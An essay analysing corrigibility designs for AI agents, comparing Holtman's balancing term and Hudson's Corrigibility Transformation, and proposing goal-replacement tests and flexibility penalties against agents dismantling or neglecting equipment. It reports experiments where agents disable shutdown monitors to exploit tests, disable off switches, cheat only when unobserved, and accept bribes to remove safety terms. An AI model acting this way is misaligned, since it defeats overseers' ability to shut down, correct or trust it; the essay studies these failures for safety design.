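Holtman first considers making the detector impossible to build. Designers could shield the agent's computer, surround it with noise generators and penalise the agent if anything enters a safety zone around them. But an agent with a faulty understanding of physics might believe that a detector would work through the shielding. It would then build one even if the detector did not work, because its calculation relies on its own beliefs about physics.

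In his second repair, the agent calculates both values with the full container function installed in the imagined world, and changes only the goal that the imagined agent pursues. A detector then finds the same function everywhere, so it has nothing to react to. The proof for this version no longer relies on the assumption about how the world reacts, but it still requires that the agent can keep its reward function intact. The balancing term in the 2020 paper likewise evaluates the old and new payloads from the same state, with the same signals from the terminal.

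Neither repair makes the agent maintain electric production again. Holtman proves that, until the button is pressed, the improved agent behaves like one that will pursue the old reward function forever. Although it has no reason to sabotage electric production in the scenarios it imagines, it still has no reason to preserve actual production.

### The same blindness in other designs

Soares and colleagues found in 2015 that an indifferent agent need not preserve its own shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes part of this finding to their model, which places the reward function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so no agent would spend resources protecting it. When he moves the reward function into the world, he proves that the agent protects the part that applies after the button press, as long as the press has some chance of happening.

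He also simulated letting the agent rewrite the reward for petrol cars after the press, originally −2, without losing any production. The agent was indifferent to raising the reward to 0.5, because electric cars would still earn 1 and its behaviour would not change. It refused to raise the reward to 1 or more. A successor with that altered function might build petrol cars after the press and so earn less as measured by the original function. The balancing term would still subtract the full value of following the original function, so the agent's total would fall. When a machine breaks, the earnings and the subtraction shrink equally, so the total doesn't change. The agent therefore protects the instruction to build electric cars but not the machines for building them.

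Holtman developed the idea of an agent that plans with a fixed payload further in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). There the designers give the agent an altered model of the world. The agent finds the best action in the altered world and carries it out in the real one. If the payload never changes in the altered world, the agent has no reason to influence the people at the terminal, and the design needs no balancing term. But the electric line also has no use in the altered world, so the agent has the same reason to neglect or dismantle it as the agent with the balancing term.

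Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* starts from a different idea. It gives the agent the ability to refuse any update at no cost, so the agent has no reason to spend resources on preventing one. It then replaces the original goal G with a new goal whose reward for an action a is

Q_G(s, a, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Q_G is the total reward the agent can expect under G if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The agent calculates this total as if it refused the updates, even if it accepts them. The small bonus δ then makes accepting them the better choice. The discount factor of the new goal is zero, so the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

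In Hudson's experiments, the transformed goal made agents accept updates. In a small grid world, agents had to cross a tile that requested a shutdown 90% of the time. Agents trained on the transformed goal accepted the shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two settings where the request was possible, while agents trained in other ways did so in less than 10%. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected such a plan. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average, but this fell to 1% when they were instructed to follow the transformed goal. None of these experiments included equipment that a later goal would need.

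The formula implies that the transformed agent has the same planning blindness. In the factory example, it compares 200 + δ for keeping the electric line with 216 + δ for dismantling it, so it dismantles the line and then accepts the new goal. A short planning horizon can otherwise protect idle equipment, but the zero discount factor does not help here because Q_G uses the original discount factor and so already includes the long-term gains from dismantling.

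Hudson's own results support this conclusion. He proves that the transformed agent has a policy that would be optimal for the original goal if that goal were certain to survive every update sent through the authorised channels. Under his definition, a goal is corrigible if guaranteeing its survival in this way would never change which actions are best. Any agent that meets this definition must treat the electric line as it would if people were never going to ask for electric cars, whether its designers used a balancing term, an altered world model or Hudson's formula. He describes the definition as fairly strict and suggests that a weaker one may be enough for some purposes, which would leave room for agents that plan for a new goal to some degree.

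Hudson argues that his method applies more widely than Holtman's because it works for an agent that knows it is part of the world. He says Holtman's 2020 balancing term, like some other designs, has difficulty with worlds that contain the agent or its shutdown signals. This criticism is fair about the agent's computer. Holtman acknowledges that his model keeps the computer outside the changing world, and that a real one could be damaged, corrupted or lose power. But his 2020 model does include the terminal and its signals, and his 2019 model also includes the reward function, though it requires further assumptions. The disagreement is about how reliably each agent would accept an update, and has little bearing on the neglect, which both designs produce when they work as intended.

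Hudson also claims that the transformation does not reduce performance, but his theorem compares the original and transformed goals only up to the first update request. It leaves out what the agent can achieve under the next goal, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still hand over a factory that cannot build electric cars.

An agent may also neglect equipment needed for shutdown. As Hudson describes it, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) requires an agent to obey shutdown requests, keep people well enough informed to know when to make them, and ensure that shutting down does no harm. Hudson's transformation ensures only that the agent obeys. The agent meets the other two requirements only if its original goal gives it reason to. If a safe shutdown depends on a cooling pump that the agent never uses in production, the designers have to give the pump some weight in the original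 goal before applying the transformation.

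## Testing for over-specialisation and judging the harm

An over-specialised agent works normally while its goal stays the same. To find out whether it has lost anything, a tester has to give it another goal and measure what it can still achieve. Holtman did this in simulation by recording each agent's actions as a string of symbols, called an action trace, and comparing the actions before and after people updated the payload. The same method works for any agent whose goal people can replace.

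### The goal-replacement test

1. List the goals that people may later give the agent. Count a safe shutdown as one of them, and write down every physical step it requires.
2. Before the agent starts work, record the value it could achieve under each goal on the list.
3. Run the agent on its current goal, leave it free to take equipment apart, and log every command it sends.
4. Save the state of the system and replace the goal through the input terminal.
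5. Measure the value the agent can still achieve. Then restore the saved state and repeat the measurement for the next goal on the list.

In a small simulation, the tester can calculate these values exactly. With a real machine, the tester has to estimate them by training a controller for each goal and measuring its score. A low score can then result from a poor controller rather than missing equipment, so the training effort should be the same before and after the run. *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (2026) reports an example. Robots produced by different learning methods performed differently, but most of the difference came from their controllers. The gaps largely vanished when the researchers kept the bodies and trained a new controller for each, using 500 trials.

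Some loss of value is normal, because machines wear and a factory with a fixed lifetime has less time left at each step. The fair comparison is with a second run, stopped at the same step, in which people keep all the equipment in working order:

share retained = value after the agent's run / value with the equipment intact

Holtman's maintenance simulation, in which the agent lets the electric line fail, shows how to use this ratio. The trace begins

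`pppppp#eee*000`

and continues with zeros until step 25. Here p stands for ten petrol cars, # for the update, e for ten electric cars, * for the breakdown and 0 for doing nothing. After the update, 19 steps remain. At a discount factor of 0.9, an intact line would earn 86.5 in that time, but the agent earns 27.1, so it has retained 31% of the value. Without discounting, it builds 30 of a possible 190 cars, or 16%.

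The six symbols before the update are the same as in a factory where nothing ever breaks. A test that ended at the update would find no fault, and neither would one that ended three steps later, when the line was still running. The measurement in step 5 therefore has to cover the whole period in which people would need the equipment.

A test that never changes the goal may even favour the faulty agent. In the earlier dismantling example, the agent that scraps its electric line earns 216 under the first payload, while the agent that keeps it earns 200. Anyone choosing by score on the current task would pick the agent that can no longer build electric cars.

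During the test, the agent also has to expect to operate for as long as it normally would. In that example, the agent needs eight steps after dismantling the line to recover the reward it gave up, so an agent that knows the run will end after five has no reason to start. Signs of a coming update can also distort the result, because an agent that plans for its next goal may preserve equipment only when it expects the change. Running the test with and without such signs reveals this effect. An agent with planning blindness should behave the same way in both runs until the update arrives.

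### Telling neglect from dismantling

The command log shows whether the agent did anything to the lost machine. To confirm the cause, the tester can repeat the run from its saved starting state while blocking every command that would alter the machine. If the machine survives this time, the agent had dismantled or converted it, and if it still decays, the cause was neglect. A converted machine still runs, so the tester has to check whether it can make the product the new goal requires.

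Agents also break things by accident, and a tester can distinguish this from deliberate dismantling by varying the salvage value. In the factory example, taking the line apart is worthwhile only if the parts add more than 2.22 in reward per step. The tester could let them add 1, 2, 3 or 4 in successive runs. A reward maximiser with an accurate model of the factory would leave the line alone at 1 and 2 and dismantle it at 3 and 4. An agent that destroys the line even when the parts are worthless has made an error or is pursuing something other than its payload. Neglect depends instead on how much reward the agent gives up for upkeep, so the tester varies that to test for it.

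One run is not enough close to the break-even point, because an agent that is indifferent between two actions may happen to choose the harmless one. Holtman therefore had his simulator find all the equally good actions and print a trace for each. Small numerical errors also matter here. In the first version of his simulations, rounding delayed the button press by one step in a few traces, an error he later corrected.

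### Grading the harm

The ratio measures how much value the agent has lost, but equal losses can cause very different amounts of harm. The table gives four grades of harm, with the factory's figures at a discount factor of 0.9. An intact electric line that runs indefinitely is worth 100.

| Grade of harm | What happens after the update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | The agent pursues the new goal at a lower rate | Half the line works, for a value of 50 |
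| Slow or costly redirection | Someone has to rebuild equipment first | Rebuilding takes five steps, for a value of 59 |
| Correction accepted but impossible | The agent adopts the new goal but has no means of achieving it | The line is gone for good, for a value of 0 |
| Failed shutdown | The agent obeys the order but cannot leave its surroundings safe | A cooling pump is missing |

Value alone does not separate the first two grades. A five-step delay reduces value by as much as a permanent 41% cut in output, but people who need the cars urgently would probably prefer the cut. So the tester should also record how long it takes to restore full output and what the replacement parts cost.

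A correction may do some good even if the agent cannot carry it out in full. When the second payload arrives in a factory without an electric line, the agent stops building petrol cars. People do not get the electric cars they wanted, but they do end the production they objected to. Doing nothing is a safe last resort in this factory, but not in a plant where something has to keep a reaction cool. A failed shutdown needs its own grade because a missing pump in such a plant can injure people even though the agent has obeyed every order.

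A value also reflects only what its reward function measures. Holtman imagines a sub-agent that runs a petrol-engine production line. After the button press, his reward function penalises finished petrol cars but not engines, so the engine line could keep running without reducing the reward. A tester who relied on the value would record a successful stop even if the line were still running. After a shutdown test, someone therefore has to check whether anything is still moving, drawing power or giving off heat.

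### The sixth requirement

Soares and colleagues set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when people press the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

These leave out the equipment for shutting down, so Holtman added a sixth, an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators "needed to make shutdown behavior minimally successful". Sensors matter as much as actuators here, because an agent with a working valve and a broken pressure gauge may not know when it is safe to close the valve.

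In Holtman's car factory, shutdown behaviour means whatever earns reward after the button press, which is building electric cars. He counts it as minimally successful if the agent could still achieve a value of 5. One step of electric production is worth 10, so a badly damaged factory can pass. The requirement is meant to prevent the two worst grades of harm and allows considerable lost output and delay.

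The requirement also concerns the agent's incentives as well as the outcome. Holtman argues that his corrected agent meets it unless the surrounding world is actively hostile to that aim. If a flood destroys the pump and no agent could have prevented it, the agent has not broken the requirement. A tester who finds a broken pump therefore has to ask whether the agent could have kept it working.

Holtman regards defining the safest possible full shutdown as a difficult open problem, because designers would have to finish the definition before they switched the agent on. He suggests instead building an agent that quickly accepts a new payload, which can then spell out how to stop each activity. This makes the instructions easier to write, but it does not protect the equipment. If nobody names the pump until the day of the shutdown, the agent may have scrapped it years earlier, so designers still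 need a list of shutdown equipment from the start.

### Evidence from systems that redesign themselves

To demonstrate over-specialisation by dismantling directly, an experiment would need an agent that can take its own equipment apart while it works, gains reward by doing so, and then receives a goal that requires the missing parts. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions, but they show that optimising a body for one task can remove what another task needs, and they suggest when unused parts survive.

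An early example comes from Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, who let simulated walkers learn the dimensions of their bodies along with the way they moved. In one experiment he rewarded a two-legged walker for having small legs, by multiplying its reward by

1 + log(original leg area / new leg area)

If the logarithm is natural, shrinking the legs to 8% of their original area multiplies the reward by about 3.5. On nearly flat ground, the walker shrank its legs that much and still scored 323 before the multiplication, above the 300 that counts as solving the task. On harder ground, with obstacles and pits, a walker with similarly small legs could not solve the task. The walker trained there kept 27% of the original leg area and scored 312.

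The bonus for small legs works like salvage value in the factory. A walker fitted to the easy course would have given up leg area that it needed on the hard one, but Ha trained a separate walker for each course and did not move a finished body from one to the other. He fixed the dimensions before each run and let each part shrink to no less than a quarter of its original size, so no walker could remove a leg. The figures for leg area come from single runs that he chose as representative.

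*Transform2Act* (2021) went further and let the agent delete its own joints. Each episode starts with a design stage, in which the agent can add or remove joints and change the length, size and motor strength of its parts. It gets no reward during this stage, so it learns which changes are worthwhile from the reward it collects afterwards, when it moves in the new body. In tests on four tasks that rewarded speed, with six runs each, it outperformed three older methods of designing bodies.

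Like the agents Holtman is concerned about, this agent removes parts because it expects more reward without them. But its deletions carry no penalty and yield no materials. They also do no lasting damage, since every run starts from the original body. The researchers kept the design stage separate from movement because an agent that changed its body while moving could break the laws of physics and exploit this for reward. That decision also ruled out the case that matters here, in which an agent dismantles equipment while it works.

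*Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* contains the closest match to the goal-replacement test. The researchers evolved the bodies of simulated soft robots for four tasks: moving over flat ground, moving over steps, carrying a box, and catching a falling box and then carrying it. They ran each learning method 20 times per task, with 200 robots in each of 50 generations. Bodies evolved for moving were generally compact, while those evolved for carrying tended to have arm-like bumps that held the box steady. When the researchers kept the bodies and trained new controllers for other tasks, performance always fell.

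The new controllers had ample training, so the researchers attributed the drop to the bodies. This is good evidence that equipment fitted to one goal serves others less well. But these bodies evolved, and no robot altered itself or gave up a part it already had, whereas the factory agent starts with a working electric line and loses it.

Optimisation doesn't always remove unused parts. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evolved robots that rotate objects resting on top of them. The best design used two appendages to turn objects and kept a third, very short one that contributed nothing. The fitness score measured only the speed of rotation, so a robot gained little or nothing by losing the unused appendage, which fits the break-even condition.

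Designers can also select for several abilities at once. Guo and colleagues evolved one robot that could rotate, flip, pick up and hang from objects in simulation. How much performance a robot loses by being versatile depends on the tasks. *MOCHA* (2026) compared three simulated cheetah bodies, each optimised for a single objective, with a general-purpose one. The general-purpose body looked and performed much like the one optimised for height, so specialising for height had given up little. The body optimised for running had short legs, which made it faster and saved energy.

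Some tasks conflict more sharply. *RoboBuilder* (2026) had agents running on the language model GPT-6 Astra design robots for an obstacle course. Separate specialist robots could cross nine of the obstacles between them, but the best single robot the agents assembled from these designs crossed seven. It failed at the rope and at a U-turn, both of which specialists had managed. The rope required a narrow, light chassis hanging from above, which did not suit the other obstacles. The researchers ran each method only once, so the exact number of lost obstacles means little. The conflict over the chassis is more informative because it gives a physical reason why keeping every ability may reduce performance somewhat.

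All these experiments concern robot bodies, so they don't show whether self-modifying programs or coding agents over-specialise. The same test is easy to apply to a coding agent, because its actuators are its software tools. A tester could give the agent one task, then ask it to restore a backup or undo a release, and check whether the tools for doing so still exist. A report that a coding agent deleted something important would be evidence of over-specialisation only if the deletion helped with the current task, for example by freeing storage, and left the agent unable to do a later one. If the agent mistook one folder for another, the remedy is different.

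### Why the training method matters

The break-even condition describes a perfect reward maximiser, which common training methods do not always produce. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies how reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error, behave when the action that takes place differs from the one they chose. This can happen because a supervisor steps in or because the agent has damaged its own actuators.

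Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

R + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The maximum assumes that the agent will be able to carry out the best next action. If a damaged arm usually does something else, the formula still credits the agent with the movement it intended. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore settles on the policy that would be best if nothing ever interfered with the agent's actions.

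The paper compared Q-learning with three other methods. Virtual Sarsa replaces the maximum over next actions with the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and it also ignores interference. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually occurred, so it learns how much reward interference will take away in later steps. Evolution strategies test whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, however they earned it.

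The researchers trained all four in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal. This earns a small reward, but many of its later moves are then random, much as if it had damaged its motors. In the other, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. After 100 million training steps, with 15 runs per method, the agents mostly behaved as follows:

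| Training method | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes |

No method did well in both worlds. An agent that ignores interference leaves the off switch alone, but for the same reason it does not protect its own actuators. A Q-learning agent might therefore damage even a machine that its current goal needs, because it does not count the production it will lose. The break-even condition would then underestimate the danger.

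Designers can avoid this by treating the damage as part of the world. If the agent learns from the action it chose, not the one that took place, it can use Q-learning to connect the whisky with the bad results that follow and learn to avoid it. Holtman's model already works this way. A command to an actuator that no longer exists has no effect, and the agent's predictions account for this. The proof for Q-learning also requires every action to take place repeatedly in every state, so it applies better to an unreliable arm than to one the agent has permanently removed.

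None of these experiments changes the agent's goal, so avoiding the whisky shows only that an agent protects the abilities it needs to earn its current reward. The study helps predict whether an agent will notice that it has damaged itself, but a tester still has to change the goal to find out which other abilities the agent has lost.

A third experiment bears on how far such a test can be trusted. Langlois and Everitt let an agent do a task either in a simulation or for real. Doing the task honestly earned a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned 1 more in either place. Whenever the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real task, which reduced the agent's reward by 3.

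In all 100 runs, the Q-learning agents tried to cheat in both the simulation and reality, so the supervisor caught them. Agents trained with evolution strategies behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality. If tests affected its reward, an agent trained with evolution strategies could likewise learn to preserve its equipment during tests it could recognise and dismantle it afterwards. Testers can guard against this by making tests look like ordinary work and by checking, without warning, what the equipment in normal service can still do.

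## Penalising the loss of abilities named in advance

By the time a test shows that an agent has lost an ability, the equipment may be gone for good. Holtman proposes that designers name another goal in advance. While the agent pursues its current goal, it then receives a penalty at every step in which the factory could no longer serve the other goal well enough. He introduced this flexibility penalty in 2019 for a single alternative goal and extended it in 2020 to any number of goals.

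### How the penalty works

In the 2020 version, the agent calculates its reward for each step as follows:

1. Take the state of the factory at the start of the step.
2. Calculate V_E, the value that an agent pursuing only the electric-car payload could achieve from that state.
3. If V_E is below 5, subtract 10,000 from the reward for the step. Otherwise, subtract nothing.

If R_P is the original petrol-car payload, the new payload is

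R_PM(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′) − 10,000 if V_E(x) < 5

R_PM(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′) otherwise

The agent can avoid the penalty without building any electric cars, as long as another agent could take over the factory and build them. It can also replace the electric line with a better one, because V_E depends on what the factory can do, not on which machines it contains.

The 2019 version, g_c, applies the same test to the reward function that takes effect when people press the stop button. Holtman built g_c into the part of the reward function that applies before the press, so it was fixed once people switched the agent on. But R_PM is a payload, so people can replace it through the input terminal.

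Neither version protects abilities that nobody has named. Holtman gives the example of people who later want the car factory to make paperclips. For such cases he defines a general payload

R_PF(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′) + Σ C_i(V_i(x))

where V_i is the value the factory could achieve under the i-th goal on a list, and C_i is a function that turns a low value into a penalty. Each goal can have its own threshold and its own penalty, and the list can include activities that have nothing to do with running a factory. Since V_i assumes that the whole factory switches to goal i, one flexible assembly line can satisfy several terms at once. A related method, attainable utility preservation, can use randomly generated goals in place of a list.

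### Why planning blindness does not cancel the penalty

The penalty is part of the current payload, so an agent with planning blindness expects to incur it at every future step if it loses the electric line, even if it doesn't foresee that people will one day want electric cars.

The penalty works even if people replace the payload before the line fails. In the maintenance simulation, the update comes after the sixth step and the breakdown at the tenth, so the agent never incurs the penalty directly. But the balancing term at the update includes V_old, the value of keeping the old payload. If the agent skips the maintenance, V_old includes a penalty for every step from the tenth onward, which lowers the agent's reward at the update.

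In the dismantling example, scrapping the line raised the agent's total from 200 to 216. With the penalty, the balancing term still adds 100 if the line is intact when the update arrives. If the line is gone, each further step under the old payload would earn 24 − 10,000, so V_old is −99,760 and the balancing term subtracts 99,760. Without the penalty, it would have added 240.

Holtman also points out that the penalty's contribution does not depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby for an earlier or later press.

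Every payload therefore needs its own penalty terms. The electric-car payload in the simulations has none, so after the update the agent has no reason to look after its petrol equipment. People who might change their minds again would have to name petrol cars in the second payload. If they forget, the agent could start taking the petrol line apart at the next step.

### The maintenance simulations

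Holtman first tested the penalty in the 2019 maintenance simulation. With g_c in its reward function, the agent gave up one petrol car to do the upkeep, and it never lobbied. In the 2020 factory, maintenance took a whole step of production. The table shows what each agent would build there over all 25 steps, counted from Holtman's action traces.

| Agent | Does the maintenance | Lobbies | Petrol cars | Electric cars |
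|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | Yes | Once | 59 | 180 |
| With the balancing term | No | Never | 60 | 30 |
| With the balancing term and R_PM | Yes | Never | 50 | 190 |

The penalty made the agent give up ten petrol cars to save 160 electric ones, so it restored the useful part of the baseline agent's foresight but not the lobbying.

These runs show that the mechanism works for an agent that knows exactly what will happen. They cover one threshold, one penalty size and one kind of loss, which was a breakdown the agent could have prevented. The calculations for dismantling below use Holtman's formulas and the figures from the earlier example, not simulations.

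### The smallest penalty that works

Let q be the penalty per step. An agent that dismantles the electric line loses q at every step from the next one onward, which totals 9q at a discount factor of 0.9. It gains 16 by dismantling the line, so any penalty above 16 / 9, or about 1.78 per step, will stop it. A penalty applied only once, at the next step, would have to exceed 17.8.

Getting the agent to do maintenance takes a larger penalty, because the work lowers its reward now, while a breakdown would lower it only later. In the 2020 factory, maintenance reduces the reward by 20 at the third step and prevents a penalty of q at each step from the tenth to the twenty-fifth. Discounted back to the third step, these penalties add up to 3.9q, so q has to exceed 5.1. In the 2019 factory, where the agent gives up only one car, a penalty of 0.51 would have been enough.

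The required penalty grows quickly with the delay. If upkeep costs c now and the line would otherwise fail for good H steps later, the agent does the work only if

q > c × (1 − γ) / γᴴ

With c = 20 and γ = 0.9, a breakdown 10 steps away requires a penalty of 5.7, and one 50 steps away requires 388. If γ is 0.5, a breakdown 10 steps away requires 10,240, so Holtman's penalty of 10,000 would be too small.

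Research on safe reinforcement learning has produced similar results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that receives −C at every step after it enters an unsafe state. If an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, the agent will always prefer a safe action as long as

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. The bound is cautious because it has to hold for any rewards in that range, but it contains the same division by γᴴ. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that a large enough penalty always exists if there is a limit on how long failure can take to arrive. It also warns that the penalty may have to be extremely large if the agent is short-sighted compared with that delay. A machine that decays over years, in the care of an agent that plans over weeks, is a case of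 this kind.

Chance also matters, as Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, found for tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. They derive the smallest penalty that makes the best policy also the safest one, whatever the task rewards are. When this penalty is larger than the worst ordinary reward, it is

(R_min − R_max) × D / C

Here D is the longest time the agent could be expected to take to finish, and C is controllability, the extent to which its actions determine whether it finishes safely. C is 1 if they determine this completely and falls towards 0 as chance plays a larger part. With rewards between 0 and 24 per step and D = 25, the penalty is 600 if C = 1 and 1,200 if C = 0.5.

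Nangue Tasse and colleagues also let agents estimate the penalty while they learn, from the highest and lowest values they have encountered so far, so designers would not have to choose a number. But the formula does not carry over directly, because their agents stop when they enter an unsafe state, whereas an agent that has scrapped its electric line keeps earning reward from petrol cars.

### What a very large penalty costs

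The advantage of setting a huge penalty, far above the minimum, is that it makes up for some errors in the agent's predictions. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that it can probably take the motors and still leave a working line. With a penalty of 2 per step, it takes them if it estimates the chance of losing the line at less than 89%. With a penalty of 10,000, it takes them only if its estimate is below about 1 in 5,600.

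For the same reason, the agent overreacts to small risks. Holtman discusses this for a different penalty of 10,000, which applies if the agent's reward function changes. He warns that in a world as rich as ours, too high a penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to protection against unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites. It would also make the agent easy to extort. Someone could get two cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function, even if the threat was barely credible.

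Both effects follow from the size of the penalty, so they apply to the flexibility penalty too. The table assumes that a lost line is lost for good and that the discount factor is 0.9.

| Penalty per step | Total cost of losing the line | Dismantles the line if it puts the chance of loss below | Pays an extortionist two petrol cars if the threat's chance is above | Gives up a full step of production to remove a risk above |
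|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 89% | 22% | never |
| 45 | 405 | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.018% | 0.004% | 0.022% |

The penalty of 45 per step comes from Holtman's method for protecting the agent's computer from tampering. He caps the reward for car production at twice the rate he expects the agent to reach over the next few months, then makes the penalty just large enough to cancel the most the agent could earn under the cap. In the factory, twice the normal rate is 40 per step, or 400 in total, which a penalty of 45 per step outweighs. The agent then cannot gain by scrapping the line, even if it finds an unforeseen use for the parts. But this penalty would not make the agent give up 20 in reward to prevent a breakdown 50 steps away. Designers who want to protect slowly decaying equipment have to accept some overreaction, find a way to do the upkeep that sacrifices less reward,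 or use an agent that discounts the future less.

He rejects the shortcut of making the penalty for tampering arbitrarily large. Under such a penalty, a capable agent would stop making cars and devote all its resources to guarding its computer against natural disasters and possible attackers. This would be economically useless and might endanger people who never meant to attack it.

An agent will accept even a large penalty if it gains enough in return. In one of Holtman's simulations, an attacker offered the agent finished petrol cars if it removed its own balancing term. The agent turned down four cars and accepted six. With the penalty of 10,000, it turned down 5,004 and accepted 5,006, since 5,000 petrol cars are worth exactly 10,000.

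Designers could avoid choosing the size of a penalty by ranking goals, for example by putting "keep the electric line" above car production. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a class where the agent can, among other things, shut down or permanently replace its rewards with a higher constant. The paper therefore gives the agent several separate rewards in a strict order, so that it considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety rewards. But ranking could make the diversion of resources worse, because an agent that puts any reduction in risk above any number of cars would devote all its resources to guarding against meteorites, unless the higher-ranked reward stops rising once the line is safe enough.

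### The threshold

The threshold determines how much of the ability the agent has to keep. A line that builds half a car per step has a value of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, so with Holtman's threshold the agent could reduce the line to 5% of its capacity without being penalised. It could even scrap the whole line if an agent with the electric-car payload could restore it within 28 steps.

| Threshold | Smallest permitted output, in electric cars per step | Longest permitted delay before full output |
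|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 28 steps |
| 50 | 5 | 6 steps |
| 80 | 8 | 2 steps |
| 95 | 9.5 | None |

Suppose the parts of the electric line add to petrol production in proportion to the electric capacity lost. Stripping 95% of the line then adds 3.8 per step instead of 4, and the agent still gains 14.2 of the original 16. With a threshold of 50, it could take only half the line, for 2 per step. If the work still takes a full step, the agent needs 2.22 per step to break even, so it leaves the line alone. A moderately high threshold can protect an entire machine if dismantling takes a long time however few parts the agent removes. If the agent can remove parts one at a time with little delay, it will take everything the threshold allows.

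A low threshold also lets the agent pass without keeping a production line. It could scrap the line and keep five nearly finished electric cars in a warehouse, and V_E would be 5 if another agent could complete them within one step.

Holtman leaves the form of C_i open, so designers could replace the sudden drop of 10,000 with a gradual penalty, such as 0.05 per step for every unit by which V_E falls below 100. In the dismantling example, fully stripping the line adds 4 to the agent's reward per step, but this penalty would subtract 5. Stripping any smaller share would also reduce the agent's overall reward. The gradual penalty therefore protects the whole line without ever exceeding 5 per step. Nobody has tested it in these simulations, and it depends on a good estimate of what the parts are worth to the agent.

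### Goals nobody listed and values nobody can calculate

The general payload protects only the goals on its list. It may also make the agent more likely to dismantle other equipment, because keeping the electric line in good repair gives the agent a new use for spare parts, which it may take from equipment that serves no listed goal. This is a reason to list goals that need widely different equipment, even if people are unlikely to want most of those goals.

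The agent also has to estimate each V_i. Holtman's learning agent requires every payload to be a program that finishes in finite time, so it cannot compute an exact value over an endless future and has to use its fixed planning horizon instead. If it plans five steps ahead, an intact electric line is worth only 41. A threshold of 50 would then trigger the penalty at every step whatever the agent did, so the penalty would not affect its choices. The same thing happens in the last six steps of a factory's life, when even an intact line is worth less than 50. A threshold set as a share of what an intact line could earn in the remaining time would avoid both problems.

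Calculating the values takes a lot of computation. A simple search over five steps, with five possible actions at each, examines 3,125 sequences. To include the penalty, the agent must also calculate V_E at each of the 781 points in that search where a step begins. Each calculation examines another 3,125 sequences, which makes about 2.4 million for every goal on the list. A practical system would have to use learned estimates, which are likely to be least accurate for equipment the agent has hardly ever used.

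Holtman uses a thought experiment to show how such errors could defeat a penalty. Sensors around the agent's computer trigger a penalty if anything enters the zone. The agent paints one of its robots with pink polka dots and drives it inside. It has never seen the sensors react to a robot with polka dots, and it wrongly puts the chance of a penalty at 0.027% per step. Holtman thinks this mistake is unlikely, and that engineers could estimate its probability well in simulation because the physics is simple. He worries more that the agent will alter the factory equipment to speed up production and fail to predict that the change will make the factory explode 20 minutes later. An agent that removes a motor because it believes the electric line can do without it is making the same kind of prediction about a change to equipment.

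A penalty on uncertainty, which Holtman suggests for car production, is a partial answer. It discourages gambles and gives the agent a reason to gather information. If designers also applied it to V_E, which he does not propose, the agent would have a reason to run the electric line now and then to check whether it still works. He warns that, as a side effect, the agent may also put pressure on the people around it to behave more predictably. That pressure would not extend to how they use the terminal.

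### Changing the terms while the agent runs

People are unlikely to get the list, the thresholds and the penalties right on the first attempt. Holtman describes managing an agent's motives as a balancing act, in which people or a partly automated system watch the effects of each setting and adjust it through the terminal. Because of the balancing term, the agent has no reason to lobby against a stricter penalty.

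A new term can protect an ability only if the agent still has it or can rebuild it. If people upload R_PM after the agent has scrapped its electric line, the agent loses 10,000 at every step until V_E is back to 5, so it will rebuild the line to that level if it can. If the parts are no longer available, the agent keeps losing 10,000 at every step and the line stays scrapped. People therefore need to name a goal well before they want to switch to it.

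### Sub-agents

The penalty also affects which sub-agents the agent builds. In Holtman's simulation with a second petrol line, the agent was indifferent between the two kinds of sub-agent until he added g_c, after which it always built the kind it could stop.

After the button press, an unstoppable second line would keep making ten petrol cars per step, each with a reward of −2. Even if the main agent built ten electric cars per step, the total would be −10 per step, for a value of −100, which is far below 5, so the penalty applies. If the second line can be stopped, the factory loses 10 in the first step while the signal takes effect and then earns 10 per step, for a value of 80. The agent still waited until after the press to send the signal, because the penalty depends only on whether the line can be stopped in time to reach a value of 5.

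The penalty does not work for a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines, because unfinished cars do not affect V_E. A longer list of goals might help, because an engine line that used up steel or floor space needed for a paperclip factory would lower the value of the paperclip goal. This is an inference from R_PF, and the longer list would not help if the engine line used nothing that the other goals need.

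Holtman considers several remedies for sub-agents of this kind:

- Society could make sure that components with a built-in stop function are always the cheapest way to build a sub-agent.
- Designers could penalise the existence of any sub-agent that the agent created and nobody can stop. They would first have to define "created" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible.
- They could keep the agent's activities separate from other people's, perhaps along the lines of property rights. "Stopping" could then mean reducing motion and energy use in whatever the agent owns.

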